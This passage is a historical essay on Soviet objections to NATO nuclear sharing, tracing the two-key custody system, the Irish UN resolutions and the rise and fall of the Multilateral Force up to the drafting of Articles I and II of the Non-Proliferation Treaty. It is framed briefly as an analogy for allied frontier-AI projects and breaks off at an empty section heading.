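# Soviet opposition to allied nuclear sharing, Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the question of allied AI projects

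## Nuclear weapons in NATO and the German question before 1960

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Article I forbids nuclear-armed members to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids all other members to receive them. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted such a ban, but the talks stalled for almost three years, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. The main obstacle was that Moscow would not accept a text that left room for America's allies, above all West Germany, to share in American weapons. A similar objection may now arise over allied AI projects, in which several friendly states jointly build, own or run frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time), with or without the United States. A model's weights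 are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run it. If Washington and Beijing negotiate limits on frontier AI, China may object to what America's allies stand to receive. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly what Moscow opposed, which requires looking first at the American warheads already in Europe.

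### American warheads, American custody

NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949, relied on nuclear weapons because it could not match the Soviet army. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, traces the policy to 1951, when American planners concluded that Soviet conventional forces could overwhelm Western Europe. The United States committed nuclear weapons to Europe's defence in July 1953, and the first arrived in September 1954. NATO then rewrote its war plans around their early and rapid use. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, the West German and Italian governments did not object to storing the weapons on their soil or ask when or how the United States might use them.

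The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 made the allies harder to satisfy. A Soviet rocket that could reach orbit could also reach an American city, and many Europeans began to doubt that the United States would defend them if that put its own cities at risk. When NATO's heads of government met in Paris that December, they had before them a plan for a common nuclear stockpile. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council in the *Report by the Secretary of State on the NATO Meeting* that the plan was originally a French idea.

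NATO's *Declaration* from the summit announced that the alliance would establish stocks of nuclear warheads, "readily available" in case of need. The governments also decided to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior military commander and always an American. Each deployment required the agreement of the states directly concerned. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, France had proposed the stockpile but then refused to admit American weapons for any forces on French territory unless it had primary control of them. Other allies signed stockpile agreements. By 1960, according to Alberque, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe.

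The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, like the 1946 Act before it, barred the US government from turning nuclear weapons over to another country in peacetime. Shortly before the summit, Time reported, Dulles explained that the United States could therefore deliver missiles to its allies but had to keep the warheads in its own "technical custody". In a war, the President could order the warheads' release under his war powers.

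Custody here means physical possession, with American personnel guarding the warhead. In the later treaty talks, control meant roughly the power to fire a nuclear weapon without the agreement of the nuclear state that supplied it, though the negotiators disputed the term's exact scope.

The bilateral agreements with the host states were vague on both points. A State Department memorandum of February 1961 quotes the clauses for West Germany, under which the United States took responsibility for custody of the weapons and would station personnel there for that purpose. Once the "appropriate authority" had released the weapons, forces would use them under SACEUR's procedures. The text did not define how American control would work in practice or commit the United States to release a weapon at any particular moment.

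### From storage to firing

NATO's usual solution was the two-key arrangement, in which the ally owned the aircraft or missile, the United States kept the warhead, and neither could use the weapon alone.

In peacetime, Americans guarded the warhead in a storage bunker, or "igloo", and the allied unit trained with the aircraft or missile without it. If war came, the President had to decide whether to release the warhead, and the order went to SACEUR. The American custodians then handed it over, and crews fitted it to the aircraft or missile and armed it. At that point the weapon passed under NATO command, and the allied crew could fly the mission or launch the missile. The division of labour was especially clear with the Thor missiles in Britain. The Royal Air Force could turn on the missile, Selezneva notes, and the US Air Force could arm the warhead. Neither government could fire a Thor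 without the other's consent.

The 1961 memorandum discusses "mated" systems, with the warhead already on the aircraft or missile before any order to release it, as existing practice. This differs from the procedure described above and from Alberque's similar account, in which crews could mate and arm a weapon only after its release. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), written by an American official who toured allied bases in April of that year, lists first among its findings how closely non-American personnel worked with such weapons. American custody gave less protection against seizure when weapons were mated, because a few American guards could be the only barrier, whereas an ally who wanted a stored warhead had to get into the bunker. Coded locks came into use only in the 1960s. Today, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the bombs are kept in underground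 vaults and the United States holds the codes.

The State Department had assured the Soviet government, in an exchange of diplomatic notes, that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons stockpiled for NATO. It did so before it had seen the custody arrangements. It asked the Pentagon for them afterwards and received the technical agreements only on 30 January 1961. An official it sent to inspect the sites the previous summer got no further than Paris because General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, objected. The memorandum conceded that with mated weapons it was virtually impossible to judge an arrangement without seeing the actual set-up. The Soviet Union had little reason to trust a claim that American diplomats could not check themselves.

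### Bonn's pledge and what it left open

In October 1954, as part of the settlement that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The pledge did not prohibit possessing such weapons or producing them in another country. West Germany could still accept a weapon from an ally, train its pilots to drop American bombs, or take a share in a jointly owned nuclear force. Adenauer made the promise to West Germany's western partners, so the Soviet Union was not a party to it and had no say if they chose to relax it.

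After Sputnik, West Germany had reasons to explore the nuclear options still open to it. A war would begin on its territory, and its defence depended on an American president who might now hesitate to use nuclear weapons. Alberque writes that Sputnik and the new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe pushed France and West Germany to discuss nuclear sharing with each other, which in turn pressed the United States to offer something better. Selezneva argues that the West German military also wanted political influence to match the country's economic weight, and quotes Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, calling nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty". The quotation comes from a 1964 statement by TASS, the Soviet news agency, so it is better evidence of what Moscow said about Strauss than of what he believed.

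Time's profile *Watchman on the Rhine* is a more reliable source on Strauss's position. It reports that he accepted American custody of the warheads but held that the custodians should obey NATO's order in combat. He wanted a "majority" of members to be able to give that order, and the Europeans to be able to decide alone in a limited war. This would have kept American custody but ended the American veto over the warheads' use. American officials also raised the idea of moving authority to the alliance. In July 1958 President Eisenhower approved a policy paper, quoted in a separate State Department note, under which the United States would consider the long-term development of a NATO authority to hold custody of nuclear weapons and control their use.

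Any such drift alarmed the Soviet Union, some fifteen years after a war in which Germany had invaded it. Selezneva writes that Soviet leaders had never meant to give their own allies access to nuclear weapons and wanted NATO to follow the same rule. Yet in the late 1950s Moscow had promised China help towards a bomb, before the two fell out. Poland had taken over German territory in 1945, and Bonn had not accepted the new border. East Germany faced a rival government in Bonn that claimed to speak for all Germans, and NATO endorsed that claim in its *Final Communiqué* (1955). The issue was also useful to the East German government, whose strength, Quester (1972) observes in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, always depended in part on disparaging Bonn. All of these countries also expected to be the battlefield. Poland responded by taking the Rapacki Plan to the United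 Nations in 1957, proposing a zone without nuclear weapons that would cover Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states.

Western governments distrusted proposals like this, with some reason. A ban on nuclear weapons in central Europe would have kept them out of German hands, but it would also have removed what NATO relied on against a larger army. In May 1957 the alliance's ministers accused Moscow of seeking a nuclear monopoly on the continent, in a statement reproduced in the UK Parliament's *NATO Bonn Meeting*. Soviet diplomats combined two complaints, one about American weapons on allied soil and one about German access to them. Washington could not agree to remove the weapons. It had more room to compromise on German access, though the two sides took years to separate the questions.

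### The Irish resolutions

Ireland, a small neutral state, made the first attempt at a general rule. In October 1958 its minister for external affairs, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that nuclear states "shall not supply" other states with nuclear weapons while talks on a test ban went on, and that the others refrain from making them. In the accompanying speech (Aiken 1958, *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*), he answered the objection that this might weaken alliances. He said that no nuclear power had yet found it necessary to put its weapons under the control of a non-nuclear ally, and that alliances change. He argued that governments would be giving up only a hypothetical military advantage to reduce the real danger of a wider spread.

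*How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* recounts from declassified telegrams that the State Department thought the idea "potentially dangerous". Aiken settled for a vote on a single paragraph recognising the danger. The Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959) records him telling the Irish parliament that it passed by 37 to none with 44 abstentions. The Soviet Union voted for it and the United States and its allies abstained, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. Aiken then withdrew the rest of his proposal.

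The exact wording of a ban on nuclear sharing mattered more each year. A ban on transferring *control* allows a two-key arrangement, because the ally cannot fire without American release. A ban on transferring *possession* makes it unclear whether a German aircraft may carry an American bomb. A ban on *stationing* rules out the arrangement entirely. The Irish draft of 1959 referred to control, and the Soviet bloc immediately noticed what that would permit. In the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959), the Bulgarian delegate complained that a nuclear state could still move weapons to an ally's territory if it kept control of them, and said that the real danger was these open transfers rather than secret ones. Vasily Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, said that the draft tacitly approved what NATO was already doing. Czechoslovakia alleged that West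 Germany was working on its own bomb and expected nuclear arms for its forces by 1961. The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959) passed by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet bloc abstained.

A year later the two sides switched votes. The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) passed by 68 to none with 26 abstentions, with the Soviet bloc voting for it and the United States abstaining. The 1959 and 1960 texts both referred to control, but Quester explains the American votes partly by wording, as if only the 1959 text had done so and therefore suited the two-key system. In a telegram explaining the decision to abstain, the State Department (1960) admitted that the 1960 wording was not strictly inconsistent with future sharing arrangements in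 NATO.

The 1960 resolution went further than the 1959 one, in which the Assembly had only asked a disarmament committee to study the matter. The new resolution called on governments to act at once, without the inspection that Washington wanted. The timing was also awkward, because four days before the vote the United States had told its allies of a plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force. Aiken's explanation of the resolution was stricter than its text. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1120th Meeting* (1960), he said that nuclear powers could keep their weapons provided these stayed "in the possession and under the control of their own forces".

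The Soviet bloc voted yes even though the gap it had condemned in 1959 remained. Bulgaria's delegate now emphasized the danger that Washington would use NATO as a cover for meeting West German demands for nuclear arms. The bloc had probably begun to see even an incomplete ban on giving up control of nuclear weapons as useful against that danger.

The 1961 version of the Irish resolution won everyone's support. In *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the Irish diplomat Seán Ronan (1961) reports that under the first draft, nuclear states would have promised not to "give" weapons to others. The Irish delegation showed drafts to both blocs and moved the mention of inspection into the preamble to suit Moscow. Under the text that the UN General Assembly (1961) adopted on 4 December, nuclear states would refrain from "relinquishing control" of their weapons and from passing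 on the information needed to make them. Other states would neither manufacture nuclear weapons nor "otherwise acquire control" of them.

The Ukrainian foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, supported the Irish resolution but regretted that it did not mention the transfer of weapons to other countries' territory. Sweden raised that issue in a rival text, asking on what conditions states might refuse to host an ally's weapons. Ireland declined to co-sponsor the Swedish text because, in Ronan's words, it could not ask states "to refuse the assistance of nuclear armed allies". The United States, Britain and several other NATO members voted against the Swedish text, but it passed. The Irish resolution passed by acclamation, which spared France from having to abstain.

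The Assembly agreed on a word but postponed the argument about what it covered. The archive's summary of the Irish cabinet paper *Non-Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1964) shows that Aiken later argued that the 1961 formula could accommodate NATO's nuclear sharing. Moscow had accepted the formula but not that interpretation.

The job of turning the Irish proposal into a treaty fell to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC). In December 1961 the General Assembly set it up to replace the Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which had broken down in 1960 before it reached the proposal. The ENDC met in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairs. It had five members from each alliance and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. France never took its seat. Neither German state was a member, so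 West Germany had to press its case through the United States, and East Germany through the Soviet Union.

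## The Multilateral Force, from proposal to abandonment

Four days before the Irish vote of 1960, Washington proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF) to its allies. It would be a nuclear fleet owned jointly by several NATO members, with sailors from different countries serving on the same ship. This joint ownership and crewing went further than the two-key arrangements. Diplomats came to call a share in the nuclear forces themselves the "hardware" solution. The alternative, "software", was consultation, which gave allies a voice in nuclear planning but no share in the weapons.

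### Submarines, then surface ships

In December 1960, the United States offered to transfer five submarines armed with Polaris missiles to the alliance. Selezneva writes that the president would keep sole control of the missiles through coded switches. Robert Bowie, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, had proposed the idea. Gerard Smith, another State Department official, hoped that it would draw Western Europe together and weaken the motives for building national bombs. Some allies would have preferred land-based missiles under a two-key arrangement, like the Thor missiles in Britain.

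President Kennedy inherited the plan and committed himself to it in a speech to the Canadian Parliament in May 1961, apparently with reservations. Admiral George Anderson, who supported the force as chief of naval operations, recalled that Kennedy embraced it "only as an idea", something to offer the allies if they wanted it. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made it public after they met at Nassau in December 1962. According to Alberque, their communiqué suggested that bombers, submarines and tactical nuclear weapons might all go into the force, under SACEUR's command.

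Two months later Kennedy changed the design to surface ships. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*, a newspaper report of March 1963, described two separate forces. For the first, Britain would assign its bombers to SACEUR and the United States would assign three Polaris submarines. Each country would crew its own forces and could take them back if it thought its supreme national interests required it. The second force, the MLF proper, would have about 200 Polaris missiles on some 25 jointly owned surface ships. No member could withdraw a ship for its own use, and mixed-nationality crews would make it hard for any one nation to seize one.

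Time reported in 1963 that the fleet would take three years to build and that West Germany had already pledged a matching contribution. It also quoted a British cabinet minister who wondered whether "a crazy military idea" could make good political sense. The American case for the fleet was mostly political, since the United States already had Polaris submarines and more were on the way.

### Who could fire

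The United States insisted throughout that no missile could leave an MLF ship without its consent. The negotiators' working assumption was that every participant would have to approve a launch. West Germany would therefore have gained a veto over a few hundred missiles that it partly owned, but no power to fire them against American wishes and no say over the much larger American arsenal outside the force.

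American officials valued the MLF mainly as a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In February 1963, Alberque notes, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years, and a month later Kennedy spoke publicly of as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. West Germany had the industry to become one of them. The MLF would give it a respectable place in the alliance's nuclear defence, tie it to American leadership and remove its reasons for building a bomb or joining a European nuclear bloc outside NATO.

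Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a fuller version of this argument in New York in December 1964. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Rusk said that it was one thing to have nuclear weapons and another to be in their bull's-eye, and that some NATO members were in range of Soviet missiles and wanted a voice in their own defence. He then said that non-nuclear members of the force could not take custody of the warheads, repair or dismantle them, learn how to make them, or use them on their own. He added that if Moscow feared that the MLF was a first step towards a national bomb, Washington could state that "the first step would be the last step".

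Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had explained in April 1963 why such promises did not reassure Moscow. Rusk had just shown him a short draft treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with a note reserving each alliance's right to create a multilateral force. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*, Dobrynin said that the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons only in its own national units and could accept that the United States had done the same within NATO. He called mixed teams from countries without such weapons "a new and dangerous step" and predicted that the situation would change again in a year or two and that proliferation would follow.

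He also predicted how this would happen. West Germany's first move, in words Alberque quotes, would be "to change the rule of unanimity to decision by majority", which would eliminate the American veto. Eight countries later took part in the detailed talks on the force. If each had one vote, majority rule would have let any five of them overrule the United States without any change to the locks or warheads.

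This was a guess about the future, but it had some basis in what people in the West were saying. Strauss had already called for a majority of NATO's members to be able to order the use of nuclear weapons. A paper filed with Hoag's *The Evolution of NATO Strategy* (1963) among the documents of a Los Angeles conference considered which targets for the MLF were most likely to persuade the United States to drop its veto. The American government also left the question slightly open. By the end of 1964, its position was that the members could reconsider the force's charter if the major nations of Europe ever united under one political authority able to decide on nuclear use. Diplomats called this the European clause.

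Any change to the charter required unanimous approval, so the United States would have had to vote away its own veto, which weakens Dobrynin's argument. Gromyko dealt with this problem better in his 1964 reply to Rusk. He said the Soviet Union could not rely on keys and similar safeguards because "all such technical devices were subordinate to policy". A later American government might want to relax the rules, and West Germany, as a large contributor to the fleet, would be in a good position to ask. The dispute was therefore partly about trust in future American governments, so Rusk could not settle it by describing the safeguards in more detail.

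According to Selezneva, Soviet spokesmen also argued that serving on the ships would bring West German personnel into contact with the engines and missiles, and that this already counted as access to nuclear weapons. Rusk denied that it was access "in the sense anybody could object to".

In *Probable Soviet Reaction to Establishment of Multilateral NATO-Controlled MRBM Force* (1962), Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged the Soviet fear genuine, though exaggerated for propaganda. He expected Moscow to do all it could to prevent the force. He also thought that once Soviet leaders had accepted that some large missile force would defend Europe, they would probably prefer NATO control with an American veto to independent national forces. Soviet files partly support his assessment. *Undated, untitled memorandum on Soviet-US Negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation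 Treaty* (1963) admits that Moscow might do better to accept a treaty that did not explicitly prohibit the MLF.

### A divided alliance

The MLF needed support from several European governments, but only West Germany clearly wanted it. In October 1963 the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece and Turkey set up a working group in Paris to settle the details. The group met until May 1965 but stalled over legal, political and technical questions, and Belgium and Turkey dropped out before it ended.

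Bonn's enthusiasm made the other allies more suspicious. On 30 September 1964 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard wrote to President Johnson that if the allies could not agree on the MLF, West Germany and the United States might go ahead by themselves, and he then said much the same in public. Johnson warned him against it a week later, but Alberque argues that Erhard had inadvertently given the plan's critics their best argument. A force meant to submerge West Germany in a group now looked like a German-American partnership. West German diplomats were already anxious. On 22 September Wilhelm Grewe, Bonn's ambassador to NATO, had warned in *Memorandum des Botschafters Grewe, Paris (NATO)* (Grewe 1964) that the project had reached a critical point, with only about two months left in the timetable that Johnson and Erhard had approved.

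France opposed the MLF from outside. It had tested its own bomb in 1960 and was withdrawing step by step from NATO's military command, and the MLF would have strengthened American leadership of the alliance. President de Gaulle's government also thought that West Germany was choosing the United States over France. According to Selezneva, France lobbied openly against the MLF from late October 1964 and pressed West Germany to stay out. The threat that France might leave NATO gave this pressure unusual weight.

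Britain's position was more awkward, because it had helped to launch the idea. In a 1963 statement to its prospective partners, published in the UK Parliament's *Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force*, the government recalled the promise at Nassau to use "best endeavours" to develop a multilateral force. The forces it listed as already offered were all national: the bombers Britain had assigned to NATO and the Polaris submarines it was going to build. Alberque writes that at Nassau, Britain had seen the MLF as a way to tie the United States to Europe and counter French influence. The switch to surface ships surprised the British government and raised suspicions about West Germany's role.

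The plan's strongest backers in Washington were a State Department group around Under Secretary George Ball. The Defense Department thought the alliance already had enough missiles and preferred to bring the Europeans into nuclear planning. President Johnson gave the State Department qualified support in April 1964. He asked it to reach agreement by the end of the year without "trying to shove the project down the throats" of the allies, and to keep West Germany "on a leash".

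The Atomic Energy Act made Congress a further obstacle. In early December 1964, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that he knew of "not one hardened supporter" in the Senate, and of many sceptics and outright opponents. Senators had listened politely to informal briefings the year before, but Hubert Humphrey, the vice-president-elect, said that their real reaction had been negative. Even a signed agreement with the allies would have needed what Bundy called a great effort of political education at home.

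### The British alternative

Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in October 1964, proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF) because it did not want to refuse the Americans outright or join a new fleet of missile ships. Its outline had four components (Her Majesty's Government, 1964). Britain would contribute most of its V-bombers, starting with 64 aircraft, and replace them with its Polaris submarines between 1968 and 1970. The United States would contribute at least as many submarines as Britain, giving a combined fleet of six or eight boats with 96 or 128 missiles. The non-nuclear allies would take part in some mixed-crew, jointly owned element. France could add whatever forces it chose.

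The British were plainly trying to keep that third component small. They called a fleet of missile ships the least desirable way to use mixed crews, because NATO already had enough strategic weapons to deter an attack and the ships would add cost, a risk of incidents at sea and possible harm to East–West relations. Their first choice was for the allies to jointly own and crew Minuteman missiles already in silos in the United States. That would have given West Germany its share without adding missiles to the Western total. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), the American record of talks on 7 December, Rusk objected that many of the Minutemen "looked across the Pacific", where he did not think NATO should become involved.

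The ANF had stricter rules on firing than the MLF. The United States, Britain and, if it joined, France would each have a veto over the use of every weapon in the force and over any change to the control system. Countries in the mixed-crew element could also have a veto if they wanted one. The charter would forbid nuclear weapons to pass into the ownership or control not only of any non-nuclear country "but also of a group of such countries". These provisions directly addressed Dobrynin's prediction, since no majority could remove the veto. Britain did leave open the possibility that a later review would allow the Europeans to cast a single vote.

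The Soviet government opposed the British ANF as firmly as the MLF, although the ANF's rules for firing should have been easier to accept. It evidently objected more to West German membership than to the firing rules.

### December 1964

Moscow had been protesting for almost two years by then. It sent Washington a formal note in April 1963 and warned NATO governments that October. The newspaper report *N.A.T.O. Force* described the warning as stern enough to make Western diplomats in Moscow re-examine recent delays to military traffic on the road to Berlin. Moscow sent Washington another formal note in July 1964 and issued a statement through TASS that November.

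Gromyko's conversation with Rusk on 5 December was the sharpest of these exchanges. Gromyko conceded that the MLF would have no military significance given the existing balance of forces. But he said that Germany had started two world wars within a generation, and that the Soviet Union would regard the creation of the force "in whatever form", and German access to nuclear weapons, as a hostile act. He said only that the Soviet Union would draw appropriate conclusions for its policy. If the United States removed this obstacle, he added, the two sides could conclude a broad agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk answered that the decision was not Washington's alone and that if the real objection was to NATO itself, he could do nothing about it.

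Wilson arrived in Washington two days later. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records that when the talks resumed on 9 December, Johnson told Wilson that the Americans were studying his paper carefully and that he wanted to look for areas of agreement "without commitment". On 17 December Johnson signed the instructions that ended the pressure on the allies.

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (NSAM 322, 1964), Johnson ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement in any forum unless he told them to. He ruled out any deal with Britain that ignored West Germany's legitimate interests, or with West Germany that ignored those of other Europeans. The United States would not support a force directed against France, or sign any agreement before exploring French opinion. Johnson saw no American need for even an agreement in principle within the next three months.

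These conditions were very hard to meet at once. Alberque argues that Johnson understood that anything acceptable to Bonn would be anathema to London, and vice versa. Yet the memorandum did not cancel the plan. Johnson wrote that if other governments wanted an early agreement, he did not want the American side to "drag our feet". He also wrote that an agreement would take Britain out of independent strategic deterrence, reduce the danger of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans" and strengthen collective defence.

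The instructions became public almost at once. Alberque believes Johnson leaked them himself to send a message to both the Soviet government and the plan's supporters in the State Department. *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy*, a press report from the same month, concluded that an early agreement on the fleet was no longer a priority. The American officials it quoted still thought some new nuclear arrangement was possible within six to twelve months.

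### From a fleet to a committee

Meanwhile, support for a non-proliferation treaty was growing in Washington. China had exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric, to review policy. In January 1965 the committee urged him to increase American efforts against proliferation substantially and "as a matter of great urgency", including through formal agreements. According to the archive's summary of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965), the committee left open whether such an agreement should make room for a force like the MLF.

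At a meeting of NATO defence ministers in Paris at the turn of May and June 1965, McNamara offered the allies an alternative to the Multilateral Force. He proposed a select committee to work out how they could consult on nuclear matters. Ten countries joined the committee, which first met on 27 November. The most important of its three working groups dealt with nuclear planning and brought together the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. In February 1966 the group's members spent two days in Washington discussing the strategic threat, the forces available, and the possible outcomes of a nuclear war. West German ministers had never before had such a regular place in these discussions.

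The Soviet delegation in Geneva also objected to the committee, complaining that it would let West Germany help plan the strategy for using nuclear weapons and share control of them. American officials could not tell whether the Soviets meant this or were only trying to divide NATO. The Soviet government's case against the fleet became less credible to the Americans because it attacked the committee in the same terms. Rusk had asked more than once whether the Soviets were objecting to proliferation or to NATO.

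Through 1965 and into 1966 the American government avoided an open choice between consultation and hardware. Ball and others kept pressing the allies for a joint force, which Johnson learned only later. American officials joined the planning group "without prejudice to the hardware solution". In April 1966 Johnson asked the State and Defense Departments for ways to involve the allies more deeply in nuclear planning. Alberque writes that Johnson's instructions excluded MLF-type mixed crews. But the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* called for two approaches, one of which assumed the creation of a "NATO Nuclear Force", and it mentioned weapons that the allies might own collectively.

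The Senate had meanwhile shown that any such force had little chance. In January 1966, Senator John Pastore introduced a resolution supporting efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Selezneva, the debate made clear that senators would not allow the transfer of American weapons to an MLF, and that the joint congressional committee responsible for the Atomic Energy Act was unlikely to approve any amendment to it. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, passed this warning on to West German ministers in Bonn that July, telling them that it made no sense to hold out for a hardware solution.

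On 30 August Foster advised Rusk that Johnson should first tell Erhard that the hardware solution was no longer an option, and that the Americans should then tell the Soviet government. Erhard came to Washington in late September, while Rusk and Gromyko were discussing the treaty's wording in New York. Erhard told Johnson that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer", provided that the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. The two leaders recommended a permanent body for nuclear planning.

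NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) that December. France, which had left the alliance's military structure earlier in the year, did not take part. According to Selezneva, the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy held permanent seats, and other members filled three more in one-year turns. This gave West Germany a permanent place in nuclear planning, but the United States still owned the warheads and could refuse to release them.

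### What ended the hardware solution

Johnson stopped pressing the allies on the MLF in December 1964, eight months before the United States tabled its first draft treaty in Geneva and nine months before the Soviet Union tabled its own. He therefore had very little left to give up by the beginning of 1967, when, according to Selezneva, he made a final decision to forgo the force for the sake of the treaty. Selezneva's account is close to the simplest one, in which the United States gave up the MLF because the Soviet Union made this a condition of a treaty.

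Morris Rothenberg took the opposite view in *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear Weapons Forces in Europe* (1982), arguing that the MLF "fell of its own weight" rather than through Soviet pressure. He compared the Soviet campaign with earlier ones. In 1957, when NATO was deciding to stockpile warheads and accept missiles, Moscow told Bonn that a nuclear conflict could turn Germany into "one big cemetery" and sent threatening letters to one Western government after another. It reacted to the MLF quickly but made few specific threats, relying on warning notes and new disarmament proposals. Rothenberg thought Soviet leaders had no need to do more because they could see the allies failing to agree. He wrote for the US Defense Nuclear Agency and relied mainly on published Soviet material, so he could not weigh what Gromyko said in private. Still,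 the American record of that conversation fits his account fairly well, since Gromyko's language was severe but his threat was vague.

NSAM 322 is the best evidence for allied division as the immediate cause. It discusses Britain, West Germany, France and the wider European consensus, and never mentions the Soviet Union. That omission is limited evidence, because the memorandum instructed officials who were about to negotiate with allies. But Bundy's report on the Senate and the British paper also support allied division as the explanation.

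The order of events is also evidence against a direct Soviet role. Johnson's guidance is dated six weeks before Premier Alexei Kosygin's letter of 1 February 1965, which Alberque includes among the Soviet approaches that led to it. Alberque also presents the British plan as a response to Johnson's retreat, but Johnson and Wilson had already discussed the plan when Johnson signed the guidance. Of the Soviet messages that Alberque cites, only those of November and December 1964 could have influenced the decision. Gromyko's warning came twelve days before the decision, and so close to Wilson's visit that the timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

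Soviet opposition probably mattered more indirectly. Britain argued, among other things, that the missile ships might harm East–West relations, and that harm was likely only because Moscow objected. The Chinese test then made a treaty more valuable to Washington. Selezneva reports that Rusk asked for authority to offer Gromyko concessions on the MLF in exchange for Soviet help in keeping China from acquiring nuclear weapons. American officials became less willing to pursue the plan over Soviet objections as its prospects in Europe and the Senate declined.

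Some historians put more weight on Washington's dealings with Bonn. Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States made military protection conditional on its doing so. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) places the decisive bargain earlier, in a largely unwritten settlement of 1963 under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and American troops would stay. Both accounts help to explain why Erhard had so few alternatives when his preferred plan failed. They explain less about why it failed, because in December 1964 Bonn still wanted the force and Washington stopped pushing for it.

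The events of 1966 fit the idea of a superpower bargain much better. By then the hardware solution was weak but had not been formally abandoned, and some officials in Washington and Bonn wanted to keep it that way. Foster advised Johnson to settle the matter with Erhard first, so that he could then offer Moscow an end to the plan. Erhard conceded while the treaty talks were making progress. The treaty then made the decision hard to reverse. Willing allies and a friendlier Senate would not have been enough for a later president to revive a jointly owned fleet, because Article I forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever".

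## Khrushchev's 1963 offer and the resistance of Poland and East Germany

The Soviet government told its allies that it was ready to sign a non-proliferation treaty that did not forbid a multilateral force, as long as West Germany could not take charge of the weapons. This was fourteen months before Gromyko told Rusk that such a force "in whatever form" would be a hostile act. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until October 1964, never got this treaty, but the episode is the best evidence that part of the Soviet objection was negotiable.

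### The American draft

Since 1962 the United States had been looking for wording that would stop the spread of nuclear weapons but still allow the MLF, and it settled on the phrase "national control". Under the U.S. State Department's *Draft Non-Transfer Declaration*, written that year, the four nuclear powers would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, directly or through a military alliance, "into the national control of individual states" that lacked them. Other governments would promise not to make the weapons or acquire national control of them. This wording would have allowed a jointly owned fleet with an American veto. A third paragraph opened the declaration to all governments and let a signatory leave if another broke its terms.

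Moscow answered on 10 January 1963 in a note that the U.S. State Department published as *Aide-mémoire, January 10*. The Soviet government liked the general direction of the draft but dismissed the distinction between national and multinational control, because "he commands the weapons who has them in his hands". It wanted to bar the troops of non-nuclear allies from even "episodic access", such as taking a turn on guard. Taken literally, this ban would have made the two-key arrangements very hard to keep. The Soviet government also complained that the terms were unequal, since the United States, Britain and France could go on exchanging weapons and information among themselves.

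Rusk gave Dobrynin a new version on 12 April. Alberque calls it a three-article draft, while Rusk spoke of two paragraphs and an explanatory minute. The closing provisions may account for the difference, and the central promise was still about national control. Dobrynin had already predicted an end to the American veto. When he said that West Germany would seek a decisive voice, Rusk answered that if he himself believed this, he would sign at once, so that governments would already be bound in five or ten years' time. According to the State Department record, Rusk also said that the United States would not object to a similar force in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Dobrynin said that Moscow did not want one and that the only solution was for the two powers to keep their monopoly.

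### The memorandum of 2 October

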